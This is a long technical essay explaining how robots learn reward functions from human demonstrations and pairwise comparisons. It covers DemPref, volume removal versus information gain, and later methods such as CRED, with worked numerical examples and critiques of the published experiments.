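The Atari agents needed thousands of comparisons because a neural network had to learn what matters in a game from the screen alone. Palan and colleagues wanted one person to be able to train a physical robot arm in about half an hour, so their method, DemPref, again models the reward as a weighted sum of a few known features. It also treats demonstrations as evidence about the reward, whereas the basic Atari method uses them only to train the policy. The resulting prior only has to be roughly right, because the person's answers to comparison questions then refine it.

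### The two stages

DemPref treats each possible reward as a vector w in a ball of radius 1, with one dimension for each feature. The direction of w gives the trade-off between the features. Its length reflects how consistently the person acts on that trade-off, because the choice formulas multiply w by β, and halving either has the same effect. Before the learner has any data, every point in the ball is equally likely.

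In the first stage the person gives L demonstrations, and the learner forms its prior with the same formula that preserves a driver's habits:

belief in w ∝ exp(β_D w·[Φ(ξ₁) + … + Φ(ξ_L)])

for every w of length 1 or less. Adding up the features in this way assumes that the demonstrations are independent once w is fixed, so that nobody takes their earlier attempts into account. Real people may well do so. Someone who bumps into an obstacle on the first attempt will probably steer unusually wide of it on the second.

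In the second stage, the learner shows two trajectories, the person picks one, and the learner updates its belief with the Bradley–Terry formula and Bayes' rule. It then uses the new belief to choose the next pair to show. The original method chooses pairs by volume removal, and a later version uses information gain.

The rationality coefficients β_D and β_C set how much weight the learner gives to demonstrations and comparisons, respectively. Palan and colleagues set β_D to 0.1 and β_C to 5. In the later journal article, Bıyık and colleagues set β_D to 0.02, and *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, Bıyık's 2022 doctoral thesis, gives the matching β_C as 1. In both cases β_C is fifty times β_D, so the same difference in reward counts fifty times as much in a comparison as in a demonstration.

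The strength of the prior also depends on how large the features are, so a demonstration isn't necessarily worth a fiftieth of an answer. Palan and colleagues define Φ as a sum over all the time steps of a trajectory. If a designer records the same movement at twice as many time steps, Φ doubles and the learner weights the demonstration twice as heavily. A designer who copies a β_D of 0.1 or 0.02 into a task with differently scaled features may therefore get a much stronger or weaker prior than intended.

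Once the belief includes answers as well as demonstrations, it has no simple shape, so the learner works with random samples from it. Bıyık and colleagues draw them with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which samples each region of the ball in proportion to its probability. Palan and colleagues also simplify the Bradley–Terry fraction to min(1, exp(w·[Φ(chosen) − Φ(rejected)])), which is 1 for all weights that favour the chosen trajectory and falls exponentially for the others as they disagree more with the answer.

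### A worked example with four candidates

This example uses made-up numbers and replaces the ball with four candidate rewards. A car has two features, progress and clearance, each added up over several time steps. The candidates are directions at 0°, 30°, 60° and 90°, where 0° means only progress counts and 90° means only clearance counts. The learner starts by giving each candidate a probability of 0.25. The person then demonstrates a trajectory with little progress and a lot of clearance, with features (1, 3). We set β_D to 1.

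| Candidate | Weights | Reward of the demonstration | Exponential of that reward | New belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | (1, 0) | 1.00 | 2.72 | 0.05 |
| 30° | (0.87, 0.50) | 2.37 | 10.66 | 0.19 |
| 60° | (0.50, 0.87) | 3.10 | 22.16 | 0.40 |
| 90° | (0, 1) | 3.00 | 20.09 | 0.36 |

The last column is each exponential divided by their total, 55.6. The 60° candidate ranks first because it is the closest of the four to the direction of the features (1, 3), which is about 72°.

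The learner then asks the person to choose between a trajectory with features (2, 2) and one with features (0, 3), which tests whether two more units of progress are worth one unit of clearance. The person chooses (2, 2). With β_C = 5, the belief becomes 10% for 0°, 38% for 30°, 52% for 60° and less than 1% for 90°. Without the demonstration, the same answer would have given 38%, 37%, 25% and less than 1%. The answer nearly rules out a person who cares only about clearance, and the demonstration makes a person who cares only about progress unlikely, so 30° and 60° together hold 90% of the probability.

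The demonstration reduces the number of questions the learner needs to ask if the person's true weights lie at 60°, but increases it if they lie at 0° and the person drove timidly because the controls were awkward.

### The missing normalising term

DemPref's prior leaves out the Boltzmann model's sum over everything the person could have done instead. Palan and colleagues drop the sum by writing the model as P(ξ | w) ∝ exp(β_D w·Φ(ξ)) and then substituting the right-hand side into Bayes' rule. The proportionality holds across trajectories under one set of weights, because they share the same sum, but Bayes' rule compares different weights for one trajectory, so the sum varies and doesn't cancel.

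This constant is a sum over trajectories, and it is different for each candidate. The constant that makes the final probabilities add up to 1 was 55.6 for all four candidates in the example, so the learner can ignore it while computing the belief.

Suppose the person in the example had only one alternative, a trajectory with features (3, 1). The probability that they demonstrate (1, 3) is then

P(demonstration | w) = exp(w·(1, 3)) / [exp(w·(1, 3)) + exp(w·(3, 1))]

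which comes to 0.12, 0.32, 0.68 and 0.88 for the four candidates. Dividing by the total gives beliefs of 0.06, 0.16, 0.34 and 0.44, so the favourite is now 90° instead of 60°. The person gave up two units of progress for two units of clearance, and the candidate that cares only about clearance explains that best. DemPref's formula never looks at what the person gave up. It gives credit to progress because the demonstration contains some, even though they could have had three times as much.

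The formula also depends on where each feature's zero is. Engineers can measure clearance from the centre of the car or from its bumper, and the two measurements differ by a constant that should not affect what we learn about the driver. Subtracting 2 from both features turns the demonstration into (−1, 1) and the alternative into (1, −1).

| Candidate | DemPref's formula, original features | DemPref's formula, 2 subtracted from each feature | With the sum, for either set of features |
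|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| 30° | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| 60° | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| 90° | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.44 |

Adding a constant c to every feature multiplies each exponential by exp(β_D c(w₁ + w₂)). This factor cancels when the sum is in the denominator, because it then appears in both the numerator and the denominator. If the sum is omitted, the factor remains, and a positive c shifts the learner's belief toward balanced weights, since w₁ + w₂ is larger for them than for one-sided weights.

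Dropping the sum would be harmless if its value were the same for every w under consideration. Among weights of equal length, it is the same when the feature vectors of the possible trajectories are spread evenly in every direction around zero. Ordinary features such as distances are never negative, so they can't be spread this way.

A small β_D doesn't help either. When β_D is small, the logarithm of the sum is close to a constant plus β_D w·Φ̄′, where Φ̄′ stands for the average features of all the trajectories that the person could have produced. The correct belief is then approximately

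belief in w ∝ exp(β_D w·[Φ(ξ) − Φ̄′])

The evidence and the error are both proportional to β_D, so lowering β_D weakens them equally. At β_D = 0.1 in the example, DemPref's formula still ranks 60° first and the correct formula still ranks 90° first, although all the probabilities are closer to 0.25.

The approximation suggests a simple repair: subtract the average features of the available trajectories before applying DemPref's formula. In the example that average is (2, 2), the value subtracted in the middle column of the table, and at β_D = 0.1 the result is within 0.001 of the correct belief. A designer could estimate the average from a sample of movements that the robot can make, but would still need to know which of them the person could have demonstrated with a keyboard. Bıyık and colleagues write that DemPref isn't tied to any particular model of how people demonstrate, so a better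 model could replace the formula without changing the rest of the method.

The second stage avoids this problem because a comparison has only two options, so DemPref keeps the full fraction and a constant added to every feature cancels. Answers can therefore correct a wrong prior. If the learner in the example starts with the correct beliefs and gets the same answer, it ends up with 13%, 36%, 50% and 1%, close to the 10%, 38%, 52% and under 1% that it reached from DemPref's prior. One answer was enough because the question was about the candidate that the two priors disagreed on.

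### One demonstration in place of ten or more questions

Palan and colleagues tested how much the prior helps in three simulated tasks. Driver is the lane-changing problem from the earlier driving studies. In Lunar Lander, a spacecraft has to reach its landing pad safely, and the features are its angle, its velocity, and its average and final distances from the pad. In Fetch, a robot arm has to reach a goal while staying low over a table and clear of a box, and the features are the gripper's average height and its average distances to the goal and the box.

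For each task, the researchers chose a plausible set of weights by hand and treated it as the person's true reward. A program simulated the person, producing demonstrations by searching for the actions with the highest true reward and sampling its answers to comparisons from the Boltzmann model. The learner began with zero, one or three demonstrations and chose its questions by volume removal. The researchers repeated each condition eight times.

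They measured progress with a cosine score, which is the average cosine of the angle between the true weights and many weight vectors drawn from the learner's belief. The score is 0 before the learner has any data and reaches 1 when all of the belief is on weights that point in the same direction as the true ones.

| Task | Questions without a demonstration needed to match one demonstration and 10 questions | Effect of three demonstrations instead of one |
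|---|---|---|
| Driver | 30 | Better, but only during the first 10 questions |
| Lunar Lander | 35 | Better |
| Fetch | 20 | Worse, though still better than none |

One demonstration thus replaced 10 to 25 questions. On the real arm, the learner took about 45 seconds to generate each question, so even ten fewer would cut the person's wait by seven and a half minutes, which is probably longer than a demonstration takes.

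Two of these figures, 30 and 35 questions, don't fit the description of the experiment, because Palan and colleagues state that they ran the algorithm with only 25. Bıyık, both with colleagues and alone, also gives 25 questions for the runs and repeats the figures of 30 and 35 without explanation. Palan and colleagues may have run the condition without demonstrations for longer than they say, or extended its curve beyond the data. In another experiment in their paper, where one version of the method had not caught up by the end, they reported only that it needed far more than 25 questions.

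If the runs did end at 25 questions, they show only that the learner without a demonstration needed more than 25 on Driver and Lunar Lander, so the demonstration still saved more than 15. The figure of 20 for Fetch lies within the stated range. The researchers released their raw data and plotting code, so anyone can check the exact numbers.

The simulations also make demonstrations more useful than they would be with real people. The program's demonstrations and answers follow the same reward, whereas the drivers in Basu and colleagues' study drove more aggressively than they wanted to be driven. The learner is also given the right features and the right model of how the program answers. The saving of 10 to 25 questions is therefore an estimate for demonstrators who are trying to produce exactly the behaviour they want and are fairly good at it.

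### Why three demonstrations can be worse than one

Palan and colleagues attribute the result on Fetch to the quality of the demonstrations. They argue that a good demonstration is much harder to provide there than in the other two tasks, and that several poor ones concentrate the belief further away from the true reward. This is plausible, but a program produced these demonstrations, so the difficulty cannot have come from a person struggling with the controls. It would have to come from the search, which may return mediocre movements when the arm has many possible ones. The program's demonstrations do vary in quality. For a different experiment, the researchers generated 100 of them and picked out the best and the worst, though only on Driver and Lunar Lander.

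The missing normalising term is another possible cause. Without it, similar demonstrations narrow the belief around the direction of their own features, which generally differs from the direction of the true weights even when the demonstrations are perfect.

A calculation with made-up numbers shows how this could slow the learner down. The task has three features, and all demonstrations have the same feature vector Φ, which points 60° away from the true weights. The true weights have length 1, and β_D times the length of Φ is 3 for each demonstration. The last column compares the probability density at the true weights with its value before any data.

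| Demonstrations | Cosine score before the first question | Density at the true weights, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 0.44 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 0.46 | 0.09 |

One demonstration doubles the belief's density at the true reward, because it shifts the belief into the correct half of the ball. By the third demonstration the density is below its starting value, and by the fifth it is less than a tenth of that value. Meanwhile, the cosine score keeps rising towards its limit of 0.5, the cosine of 60°. So a learner with more demonstrations can have a better score before the first question and still need more answers to reach the true reward. Anyone who uses the initial score to decide how many demonstrations to collect will collect too many.

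It is harder to tell whether this happened on Fetch. If the formula used the gripper's plain distance to the goal, that feature was never negative, and every demonstration would have pushed the learner towards rewarding distance from the goal, even though the feature's true weight was −0.6. But Lunar Lander has two features of the same kind, both with negative true weights, and demonstrations helped there. So the program probably shifted or transformed the distances before using them, and the size of the error would then depend on how it did that. The experiments don't distinguish this explanation from poor demonstrations, and both may be true.

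Palan and colleagues used a single demonstration in their remaining experiments that start from demonstrations, because one had helped in all three tasks. Bıyık and colleagues list how many demonstrations to use, and which ones, as open problems. The calculation suggests that no fixed number will suit every task, since the turning point depends on the scale of the features and on how far the demonstrations point from the true reward.

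Dividing β_D by the number of demonstrations avoids overconfidence when there are several. The belief stays about as spread out as it would be after one demonstration, while random slips still average out. Errors that the demonstrations share remain, so later methods try to work out which parts of a demonstration to trust.

### When an important feature is missing

DemPref's comparisons are meant to correct errors from the demonstrations, and in these simulations they did. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) tested whether this still holds when the learner lacks some of the relevant features. 500 simulated people each gave one demonstration of a task with three relevant features, then answered ten comparisons. One version of DemPref was given all three features, and another only two.

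The version with two features got worse as it received more answers. Suppose, in the car example, that the person hates sudden braking, but the learner's only features are progress and clearance. The learner shows a fast trajectory with hard braking and a slow, smooth one. The person picks the smooth one, and the learner infers that they dislike progress. If fast trajectories usually involve hard braking, each further answer reinforces this mistake.

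The paper proposes a rival method that doesn't assume the robot has been given every relevant feature. That method beat DemPref in this test, and there was an incentive to find a task that exposes DemPref's weakness. The weakness is still real, and it affects any learner with a fixed list of features. When a person's answers seem to make a robot worse, asking more questions may not help, and the designer should first look for something that the features leave out.

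### Fifteen people and a robot arm

Palan and colleagues then tested DemPref on a physical Fetch robot, whose arm has seven joints. They recruited 15 people, six of whom had some experience in robotics. As in the simulation, the task was to move the gripper as close as possible to a goal without hitting a box or rising far above the table, where it might knock things over. After some practice, participants gave demonstrations by steering the gripper with a keyboard.

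Every participant trained the robot twice, and the researchers varied which system came first. One system learned from five demonstrations alone, by inverse reinforcement learning. The other was DemPref, with one demonstration and 15 questions. The researchers chose these amounts because they let a simulated person teach both systems about equally well. If real people did better with one system, that would suggest they differ from the simulated person in how well they demonstrate or answer questions.

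The researchers then trained the robot in simulation with each learned reward and had it carry out three movements on the real arm. They rearranged the scene for these movements to expose any reward that suited only the original layout. Participants watched the movements, rated each system on a seven-point scale, and said which robot had done the task better and which system they would rather use again.

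DemPref did significantly better on both questions (p = 0.0201 for each). Many participants had struggled with the keyboard, and one wrote, "I had a hard time controlling the robot". But participants didn't find DemPref significantly easier to use (p = 0.297). Several complained about waiting about 45 seconds for each question, which adds up to more than eleven minutes over 15 questions, and one found it hard to tell what the questions were meant to find out. With only 15 people, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference in ease.

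Palan and colleagues were surprised by how badly the robot did after learning from demonstrations alone. In many cases it didn't try to reach the goal. The learner had often given too much weight to avoiding the box, and in one of the two test scenes the box was closer to the robot than in training. The learned penalty for going near the box outweighed the reward for reaching the goal, so the robot stayed away from both. The researchers call this a kind of overfitting to the training scene and expect better features and more varied scenes to reduce it.

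A missing normalising term would cause the same fault if most of the movements available in the training scene stay far from the box, because the learner would then treat an ordinary distance from it as evidence of a strong preference. The paper describes both the demonstration-only system and DemPref's first stage as Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, so the two probably used the same formula. DemPref may therefore have beaten a weaker baseline than one that accounted for the other available movements.

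DemPref gets the same fault from its single demonstration, but its questions can correct it. In a video accompanying the paper, the learner shows one movement towards the goal and one away from it, and asks the person which is better. The learner finds out directly from the answer whether the person wants the arm to reach the goal. Five demonstrations had apparently failed to convey this in many cases.

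The participants also knew which system they had used to train each robot, since they rated how easy each one was to train. Someone who had just struggled through five demonstrations with the keyboard may have judged the resulting robot more harshly. This probably doesn't account for the whole difference, because the failure to move towards the goal was obvious.

The larger gap is that nobody in the study trained the robot with comparisons alone. The study supports adding questions to a demonstration, but it can't show whether the demonstration helped, because 15 questions alone might have produced an equally good robot. The simulations did test comparisons alone, and on the Fetch task the demonstration was worth ten questions, but a program gave that demonstration. A demonstration from a person at a keyboard could be worth fewer than ten, or could even leave the learner worse off than no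 demonstration would.

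## How the choice of questions changes after a demonstration

A demonstration lets the learner predict the answers to the broadest questions. The learner therefore learns more from questions about the parts of the reward that the demonstration left uncertain.

### The best question before and after

The DemPref example has four candidate rewards, at 0°, 30°, 60° and 90°, where 0° means only progress counts and 90° means only clearance counts. If we assume for now that the person never makes a mistake, each question divides the possible rewards at some angle. A person whose weights lie below that angle picks the option with more progress, and a person whose weights lie above it picks the option with more clearance. The dividing angle is 45° when the choice is between one extra unit of progress and one extra unit of clearance, and 75° when it is between 3.7 extra units of progress and one of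 clearance.

If a share p of the learner's belief lies on one side of the line, the answer is worth H(p) bits:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

H is the entropy of the answer, which measures how uncertain the learner is about what the person will choose. It equals 1 when both answers are equally likely and 0 when the learner already knows the answer.

| Dividing line | Value before the demonstration | Value after the demonstration |
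|---|---|---|
| 15° | 0.81 bits | 0.28 bits |
| 45° | 1.00 bits | 0.80 bits |
| 75° | 0.81 bits | 0.94 bits |

Before the demonstration, each of the four candidates has a probability of 25%, and the best question is whether the person leans towards progress or clearance. After it, the probabilities are 5%, 19%, 40% and 36%. It is now fairly certain that the person leans towards clearance, and the main uncertainty is whether they care about progress at all, which the line at 75° tests.

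Without a demonstration, the learner always identifies the right candidate in two questions. After a demonstration, it needs one question if the person is at 90°, two if they are at 60°, and three if they are at 30° or 0°. Weighted by the learner's own probabilities, the average is 1.9 questions. The saving is tiny because there were only two bits to learn. A demonstration can save many more questions when there are many features.

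A misleading demonstration can both give the learner a wrong belief and steer it away from the question that would correct that belief fastest. In the example, suppose the person is really at 0°. Their answer at the 75° line raises the probability of 0° from 5% to 8%, whereas their answer at the 45° line would have raised it to 20%.

### Why volume removal can pick two identical trajectories

When people sometimes answer incorrectly, an answer no longer completely rules out the reward functions that disagree with it, so the learner needs a rule for scoring possible questions. The original DemPref uses volume removal.

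The learner's belief is a probability distribution over the weights w, so the total volume under it is 1. When the person picks an option, the learner multiplies the belief at each w by the probability that someone with those weights would pick it. These probabilities are at most 1, so the volume shrinks. Bayes' rule then scales the volume back up to 1, but volume removal measures the loss before this step.

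Let p be the average, over the belief, of the probability that the person picks the first option. If they do pick it, the heap shrinks to p, so the answer removes 1 − p. If they pick the other option, the answer removes p. The learner expects these answers with probabilities p and 1 − p, so the expected loss is

p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p)

This is largest at p = 1/2, where it equals 1/2. The score depends only on p, so any question whose two answers the learner considers equally likely gets the highest score.

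A question that offers two identical trajectories gets the highest possible score but teaches the learner nothing. Whatever their weights, the person has to choose at random, so p is 1/2. The answer removes half the volume by multiplying the whole belief by 1/2, and scaling it back up restores the original belief exactly. Bıyık and colleagues prove that with K options the score cannot exceed 1 − 1/K, and that K copies of one trajectory reach that limit. Their written proof averages over the answers differently from the formula they use to choose questions. Taken literally, the proof's average would give the easiest questions a score near zero, but the theorem holds with either one.

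A learner may well ask a person to compare two nearly identical movements, though it is unlikely to show two exact copies. Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a car that has narrowed its passenger's preferred merging speed to between 20 and 30 miles per hour. Asking the passenger to choose between 24.9 and 25.1 would split that range in half, but no passenger could tell the two speeds apart.

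The proof assumes the full Bradley–Terry fraction. The simplified fraction that Palan and colleagues use gives each of two identical options a probability of 1. Choosing either one then removes no volume, so the identical pair gets the worst score instead of the best. The simplification avoids the flaw, though it was probably meant only to make the calculation easier. Palan and colleagues report a different problem, which is that the search for a good pair can get stuck at a local optimum, where choosing either trajectory gives little information about what the person wants.

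### Information gain: subtracting the person's own uncertainty

*Asking Easy Questions* (2019), a conference paper that Bıyık and colleagues later built into their journal article, replaces volume removal with information gain. This is the amount by which the learner expects an answer to reduce the entropy of its belief:

information gain = H(w) − H(w | answer)

Here H(w | answer) is the average entropy that remains once the learner has the answer. Computing it directly is awkward because the belief covers a continuous range of weights. But the joint entropy of the weights and the answer can be split in two ways:

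H(w) + H(answer | w) = H(answer) + H(w | answer)

Rearranging gives a form that only needs the entropy of a two-way choice:

information gain = H(answer) − H(answer | w)

The first term is the learner's uncertainty about what the person will answer. The second is the person's own uncertainty, or how unpredictable the answer would be even to someone who knew the weights exactly. For two identical trajectories both terms are 1 bit, so the gain is 0, its minimum. The gain is also close to 0 when the two options are nearly tied under all plausible weights. It reaches 1 bit only when half the learner's belief is on weights that firmly favour one option and the other half is on weights that firmly favour the other. Such a question is also easy to answer, because one option clearly suits the person better whatever they want.

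The table applies both rules to the example after the demonstration, with β = 5 for the answers. In each of the last three rows, the two options differ by the same overall amount, so none of these questions has the advantage of a larger difference.

| Question | Learner's prediction that the person picks more progress | Volume removal score | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical trajectories | 50% (a random pick) | 0.50 | 0 bits |
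| 2 more progress or 1 more clearance | 51% | 0.50 | 0.61 bits |
| 2.2 more progress or 0.6 more clearance (75° line) | 64% | 0.46 | 0.72 bits |
| 1.6 more progress or 1.6 more clearance (45° line) | 25% | 0.38 | 0.64 bits |

The second row is the question the learner asked in the DemPref example. It separates 90° from the other candidates, but a person at 60° has only a weak preference between the options and would pick the one with more progress just 66% of the time. Volume removal still ranks this question above the one at the 75° line because its predicted answer is closer to fifty-fifty. Information gain ranks the question at the 75° line higher because a person at 60° would pick the option with more progress 95% of the time.

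If people never made mistakes, the second term would be zero, and information gain and volume removal would choose the same pairs. The whole advantage of information gain therefore comes from its model of human error, and that model needs a reasonable β. A learner that greatly overestimates how reliably people answer will treat near-ties as informative and choose questions more like those volume removal would pick.

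The two rules take about the same time to compute. For both, the learner draws M sample weights from its belief, computes the choice probabilities for each, and averages. Both rules look only one question ahead, because finding the best sequence of questions is computationally intractable in general. Volume removal is guaranteed to remove nearly as much volume this way as the best sequence would, but the guarantee means little when an answer chosen at random counts as removing half the volume. Information gain has no comparable guarantee, so the case for it rests on experiments.

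### Tests of the two rules

Bıyık and colleagues compared the rules in four simulated tasks: Driver, Fetch, a robot that tosses an object into baskets, and an abstract system with six state variables. In each task, they ran the learner 100 times with randomly generated rewards, and a program gave noisy answers. The learner chose its questions from 500,000 random ones with precomputed features. It learned faster with information gain in every task. In every task but Fetch, they also tried searching over all possible movements instead of using this pool, and information gain again led to faster learning. The program gave fewer wrong answers to the questions chosen by information gain, especially early on.

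Allowing the program to answer "About Equal" helped both rules, though information gain stayed ahead. It also removes the flaw that Bıyık and colleagues had proved, that volume removal gives its highest score to a pair of identical trajectories. With three possible answers, volume removal scores a question highest when all three are equally likely. At the setting they used, a person comparing two identical trajectories would say "About Equal" 46% of the time and pick each trajectory 27% of the time, so the identical pair no longer scores highest.

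They then tested the rules on people, with 15 participants in the Driver and tossing simulations and 12 with the physical Fetch arm. Participants first ranked the features by importance, to encourage them to answer consistently. Each then answered 30 questions per task, 15 from each rule, in random order and without knowing which rule had produced each one. After every question, they rated how easy it was to choose and said whether they could tell the two options apart.

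In all three tasks, people found the questions from information gain easier (p < 0.005). They also reported fewer pairs that they couldn't tell apart, and this difference was significant in the two simulations. At the end of each simulation, participants watched one trajectory optimised for each learned reward and on average preferred the one from information gain (p < 0.05). The researchers left this step out for the arm because optimising its movements would have taken too long. The p-values for ease are only approximate, since the test treats the ratings of the two kinds of question as if they came from separate groups of people. Still, all three measures favour information gain, and participants didn't know which rule they were favouring.

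Bıyık and colleagues cite later research suggesting that the easy questions chosen by information gain can mislead people into thinking the robot hasn't understood what it has learned. This can happen because the person sees only the robot's questions, which are all about what it is still unsure of, even when it is sure about almost everything else.

None of these tests is described as using a demonstration. The learner started from a uniform belief unless the researchers specified otherwise. The tests of zero, one and three demonstrations used volume removal, as did the study with 15 people training the Fetch arm. The evidence that demonstrations save questions and the evidence that information gain produces better questions therefore come mostly from separate experiments, and adding the two savings together would be a mistake. A demonstration might even reduce the advantage of information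 gain, if it removes the need for some of the early questions where that rule helped most. It might also increase the advantage, because the candidates that remain after a demonstration are similar to one another, which makes near-ties more common.

### Keeping the demonstration in the question

In the basic version of DemPref, the demonstration affects the questions only through the learner's belief about the reward. In the version Palan and colleagues call iterated correction, the person also ranks the demonstration against two new trajectories, and the learner includes the top-ranked one in the next question. If there are several demonstrations, the learner keeps them all and draws one at random for each question. Iterated correction therefore gives every question at least one sensible option, which avoids the questions with only absurd options that Katz and colleagues found in driving.

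To learn from a ranking, the learner needs its probability under each set of weights. The Plackett–Luce model treats a ranking as a series of choices: the person picks the best option, sets it aside, and picks the best of those left. Writing R for the reward w·Φ(ξ) of each option, the probability of ranking a first, b second and c third is

P(a, b, c | w) = exp(βR_a) / [exp(βR_a) + exp(βR_b) + exp(βR_c)] × exp(βR_b) / [exp(βR_b) + exp(βR_c)]

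In the running example, suppose the learner shows the person their demonstration, with features (1, 3), beside the trajectories (2, 2) and (0, 3), and the person ranks the three in that order. With β = 5, a person at 60° would give this ranking with probability 53%, compared with 14% at 30° and less than 1% at 0° or 90°. The learner's belief in 60° rises from 40% to 88%, whereas it rose to 52% when the person only chose (2, 2) over (0, 3).

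A ranking can carry more information than a single choice because it has more possible outcomes. Three options have six possible orders, so ranking them can carry up to 2.6 bits, compared with 1.6 for picking the best of three and 1 for choosing between two. Palan and colleagues tested this on Driver and Lunar Lander, without demonstrations. With either three or five options, the learner did significantly better when it used the full ranking instead of only the top choice. Ranking three options worked as well as picking the best of five. These results compare performance per question, though, and ranking three movements takes a person more effort than picking a favourite.

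In the test of iterated correction, the learner started from either the best or the worst of 100 demonstrations generated by a program. The table gives the number of questions ordinary DemPref needed to match the score iterated correction reached after 10 questions.

| Starting demonstration | Driver | Lunar Lander |
|---|---|---|
| Worst of 100 | Far more than 25 | About 20 |
| Best of 100 | About 20 | About 15 |

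The improvement was significant in every case except Lunar Lander with the good demonstration. Palan and colleagues attribute the smaller benefit from good demonstrations to volume removal, the method the learner uses to choose questions. It selects for trajectories that differ widely from one another, but any trajectory better than a good demonstration will probably resemble that demonstration.

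This comparison may be unfair to ordinary DemPref. Palan and colleagues describe it as showing two trajectories and receiving one choice, and they do not state that they gave it a third option for this test. If they didn't, ten rankings could carry as much information as 26 choices, enough to explain three of the four results without any special benefit from the demonstration. Richer answers could also explain why the gain was larger with poor demonstrations, since a learner with a worse prior has more to correct. A fair test would have both learners ask for rankings of three trajectories and include the stored trajectory in only one learner's questions.

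Iterated correction also doesn't fix volume removal's flaw. Three identical trajectories would give each of the six rankings a probability of one-sixth, which is again the best possible score. Real people might also rank a movement first because they recognise it as their own, much as most of Basu and colleagues' participants favoured the driving style they thought was theirs. Tests with a simulated person can't detect this, and the study with the physical arm did not use iterated correction.

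### Better questions without any demonstration

A demonstration's value depends on how well the learner would have done without it, and methods that use only comparisons have improved since DemPref. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that even a good selection rule cannot pick an informative question if none of the candidates is informative. Random movements rarely reveal the difference between two plausible rewards, and some differences can't show up at all in a given scene. For example, comparing a delivery robot's routes cannot show how its owner feels about gravel if no route crosses any.

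CRED generates each question in four steps:

1. It samples weights from the current belief and keeps a small set that point in very different directions.
2. For each of these, it computes the trajectory that would be best if those weights were correct.
3. It calculates the information gain for every pair of these trajectories and keeps the best pair.
4. It repeats this in other scenes, changing the terrain or the position of objects, and shows the person the most informative pair it has found in any of them.

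The method chooses which scenes to try using Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the scores so far and uses it to pick the next candidate. Changing the scene gives comparisons an advantage that Palan and colleagues had associated with demonstrations from varied environments. People can judge simulated movements, so nobody has to rebuild a room.

Tung and colleagues tested CRED with ten simulated people in three tasks: landing a spacecraft in wind, carrying coffee across a cluttered table, and delivering food over different surfaces. The correlation between the true and learned rewards passed 0.95 within four questions on the landing task and ten on the table task. CRED took about 16 questions on the delivery task, where its final correlation was 0.91. Removing either the varied scenes or the sampling of possible rewards made it slower or less accurate. Choosing scenes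 at random was also usually worse. The one exception was a version with random movements on the delivery task, but the people who later tried that version found its questions harder to interpret.

In one study, 25 people each answered six questions per task for each of three methods. The median correlation for CRED was 0.97 on the table task and 0.78 on the delivery task, compared with 0.75 and 0.57 for random movements in random scenes. Participants also rated CRED's questions as easier to answer, with a median of 6 out of 7 against 4.5, and reported less mental effort. But the researchers had told them what to prefer, such as keeping the coffee away from electronics, so the study measured how well people can teach a preference they have been given, and their own preferences may be less clear to them.

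*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) uses information gain to choose questions when the reward is a neural network. This is difficult because it requires drawing samples from a belief over thousands of network parameters. The usual substitute is disagreement among several networks, as in the Atari work. Zhou and Biyik's method, PreferenceEKF, instead keeps a belief over 200 combinations of parameters. It updates this belief after each answer with an extended Kalman filter, a standard technique for revising a bell-shaped estimate as measurements arrive. The filter uses each answer once, without retraining on earlier ones, and ran about five times as fast as training five networks.

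They tested it with 60 questions per run on 12 simulated control tasks, mostly with answers from a program. It predicted held-out answers as well as or better than four other ways of representing uncertainty. They also tried three rules for choosing questions: information gain, disagreement and entropy. Only information gain did at least as well as random choice for all five methods. Disagreement's weaker results suggest that the disappointing results of chosen questions on Atari were partly due to the rule. Entropy uses only the first term of information gain, so, like volume removal, it can choose questions that compare identical trajectories.

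Policies trained on the rewards from all five methods performed about equally well, so the better predictions did not lead to clearly better behaviour. These policies performed as well as or slightly worse than policies trained on the true reward. With answers from a crowd of real people, none of the methods predicted well, which Zhou and Biyik attribute to the mix of preferences in the crowd.

Information gain may not be the best way to choose questions either, because it assumes that the learner can predict the features of each option it offers. This assumption fails for a device such as a powered leg brace, where nobody knows how a setting will affect someone until they have walked with it. In *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, Park and Collins (2026) have the person compare each new setting with the previous one, and choose settings that improve both the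 learner's predictions and its estimate of the reward. In simulations, their method learned the reward from fewer trials than information gain did.

### How many questions are left to save

A demonstration almost certainly replaces fewer questions when the baseline is better. If a demonstration supplies 5 bits about the reward, it replaces ten questions that yield half a bit each, but only about six that yield 0.8 bits each. DemPref saved 10 to 25 questions compared with volume removal, so a demonstration would probably save fewer for a learner that uses information gain.

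The demonstration still helps, however. In an experiment on the order of the two sources, Bıyık and colleagues included a learner that used information gain but no demonstration. Over 100 runs in each of four tasks, it scored significantly lower than learners that also had a demonstration, especially after only a few questions. This was close to the best case for demonstrations, because the researchers used the trajectory with the highest true reward from their pool of trajectories for 500,000 questions, which is far better than a person could demonstrate with a keyboard.

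Prior beliefs can also matter when real people answer well-chosen questions. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) asks about features that people's input has left underspecified. In its study with 12 participants, the prior had a large effect on the rewards of the participants' robots after ten questions.

A demonstration may save very few questions compared with using CRED alone. In Lunar Lander, CRED reaches a correlation of 0.95 after four questions, so watching a demonstration first can save at most four, and steering the spacecraft by hand could easily take longer than answering them. The four questions can't be compared directly with DemPref's 35, because CRED's version of the task had only two features, while DemPref's had four and measured success differently. A demonstration could save more questions in the delivery task, where CRED needs about 16.

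Tung and colleagues did not test CRED with a demonstration. They started from a uniform belief in every experiment, although they note that domain knowledge could supply a different one. A demonstration could do the same, and it would also change the questions, because CRED builds their trajectories and scenes from weights sampled from the belief. After a demonstration of ordinary driving, CRED would stop sampling weights that reward crashing. If the demonstration included a bad habit, CRED would also be less likely to sample weights that favor the opposite behavior.

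For neural networks, the effect of a demonstration on the choice of questions may depend on where the trajectories come from. Zhou and Biyik do not test demonstrations in their main experiments, but their learner selects questions from existing recordings, some from a human operator or an expert policy. Its questions can therefore include competent behaviour from the beginning. The Atari learners' questions could include only clips of their own play, and no selection rule can find an informative pair when every clip shows an agent making no progress.

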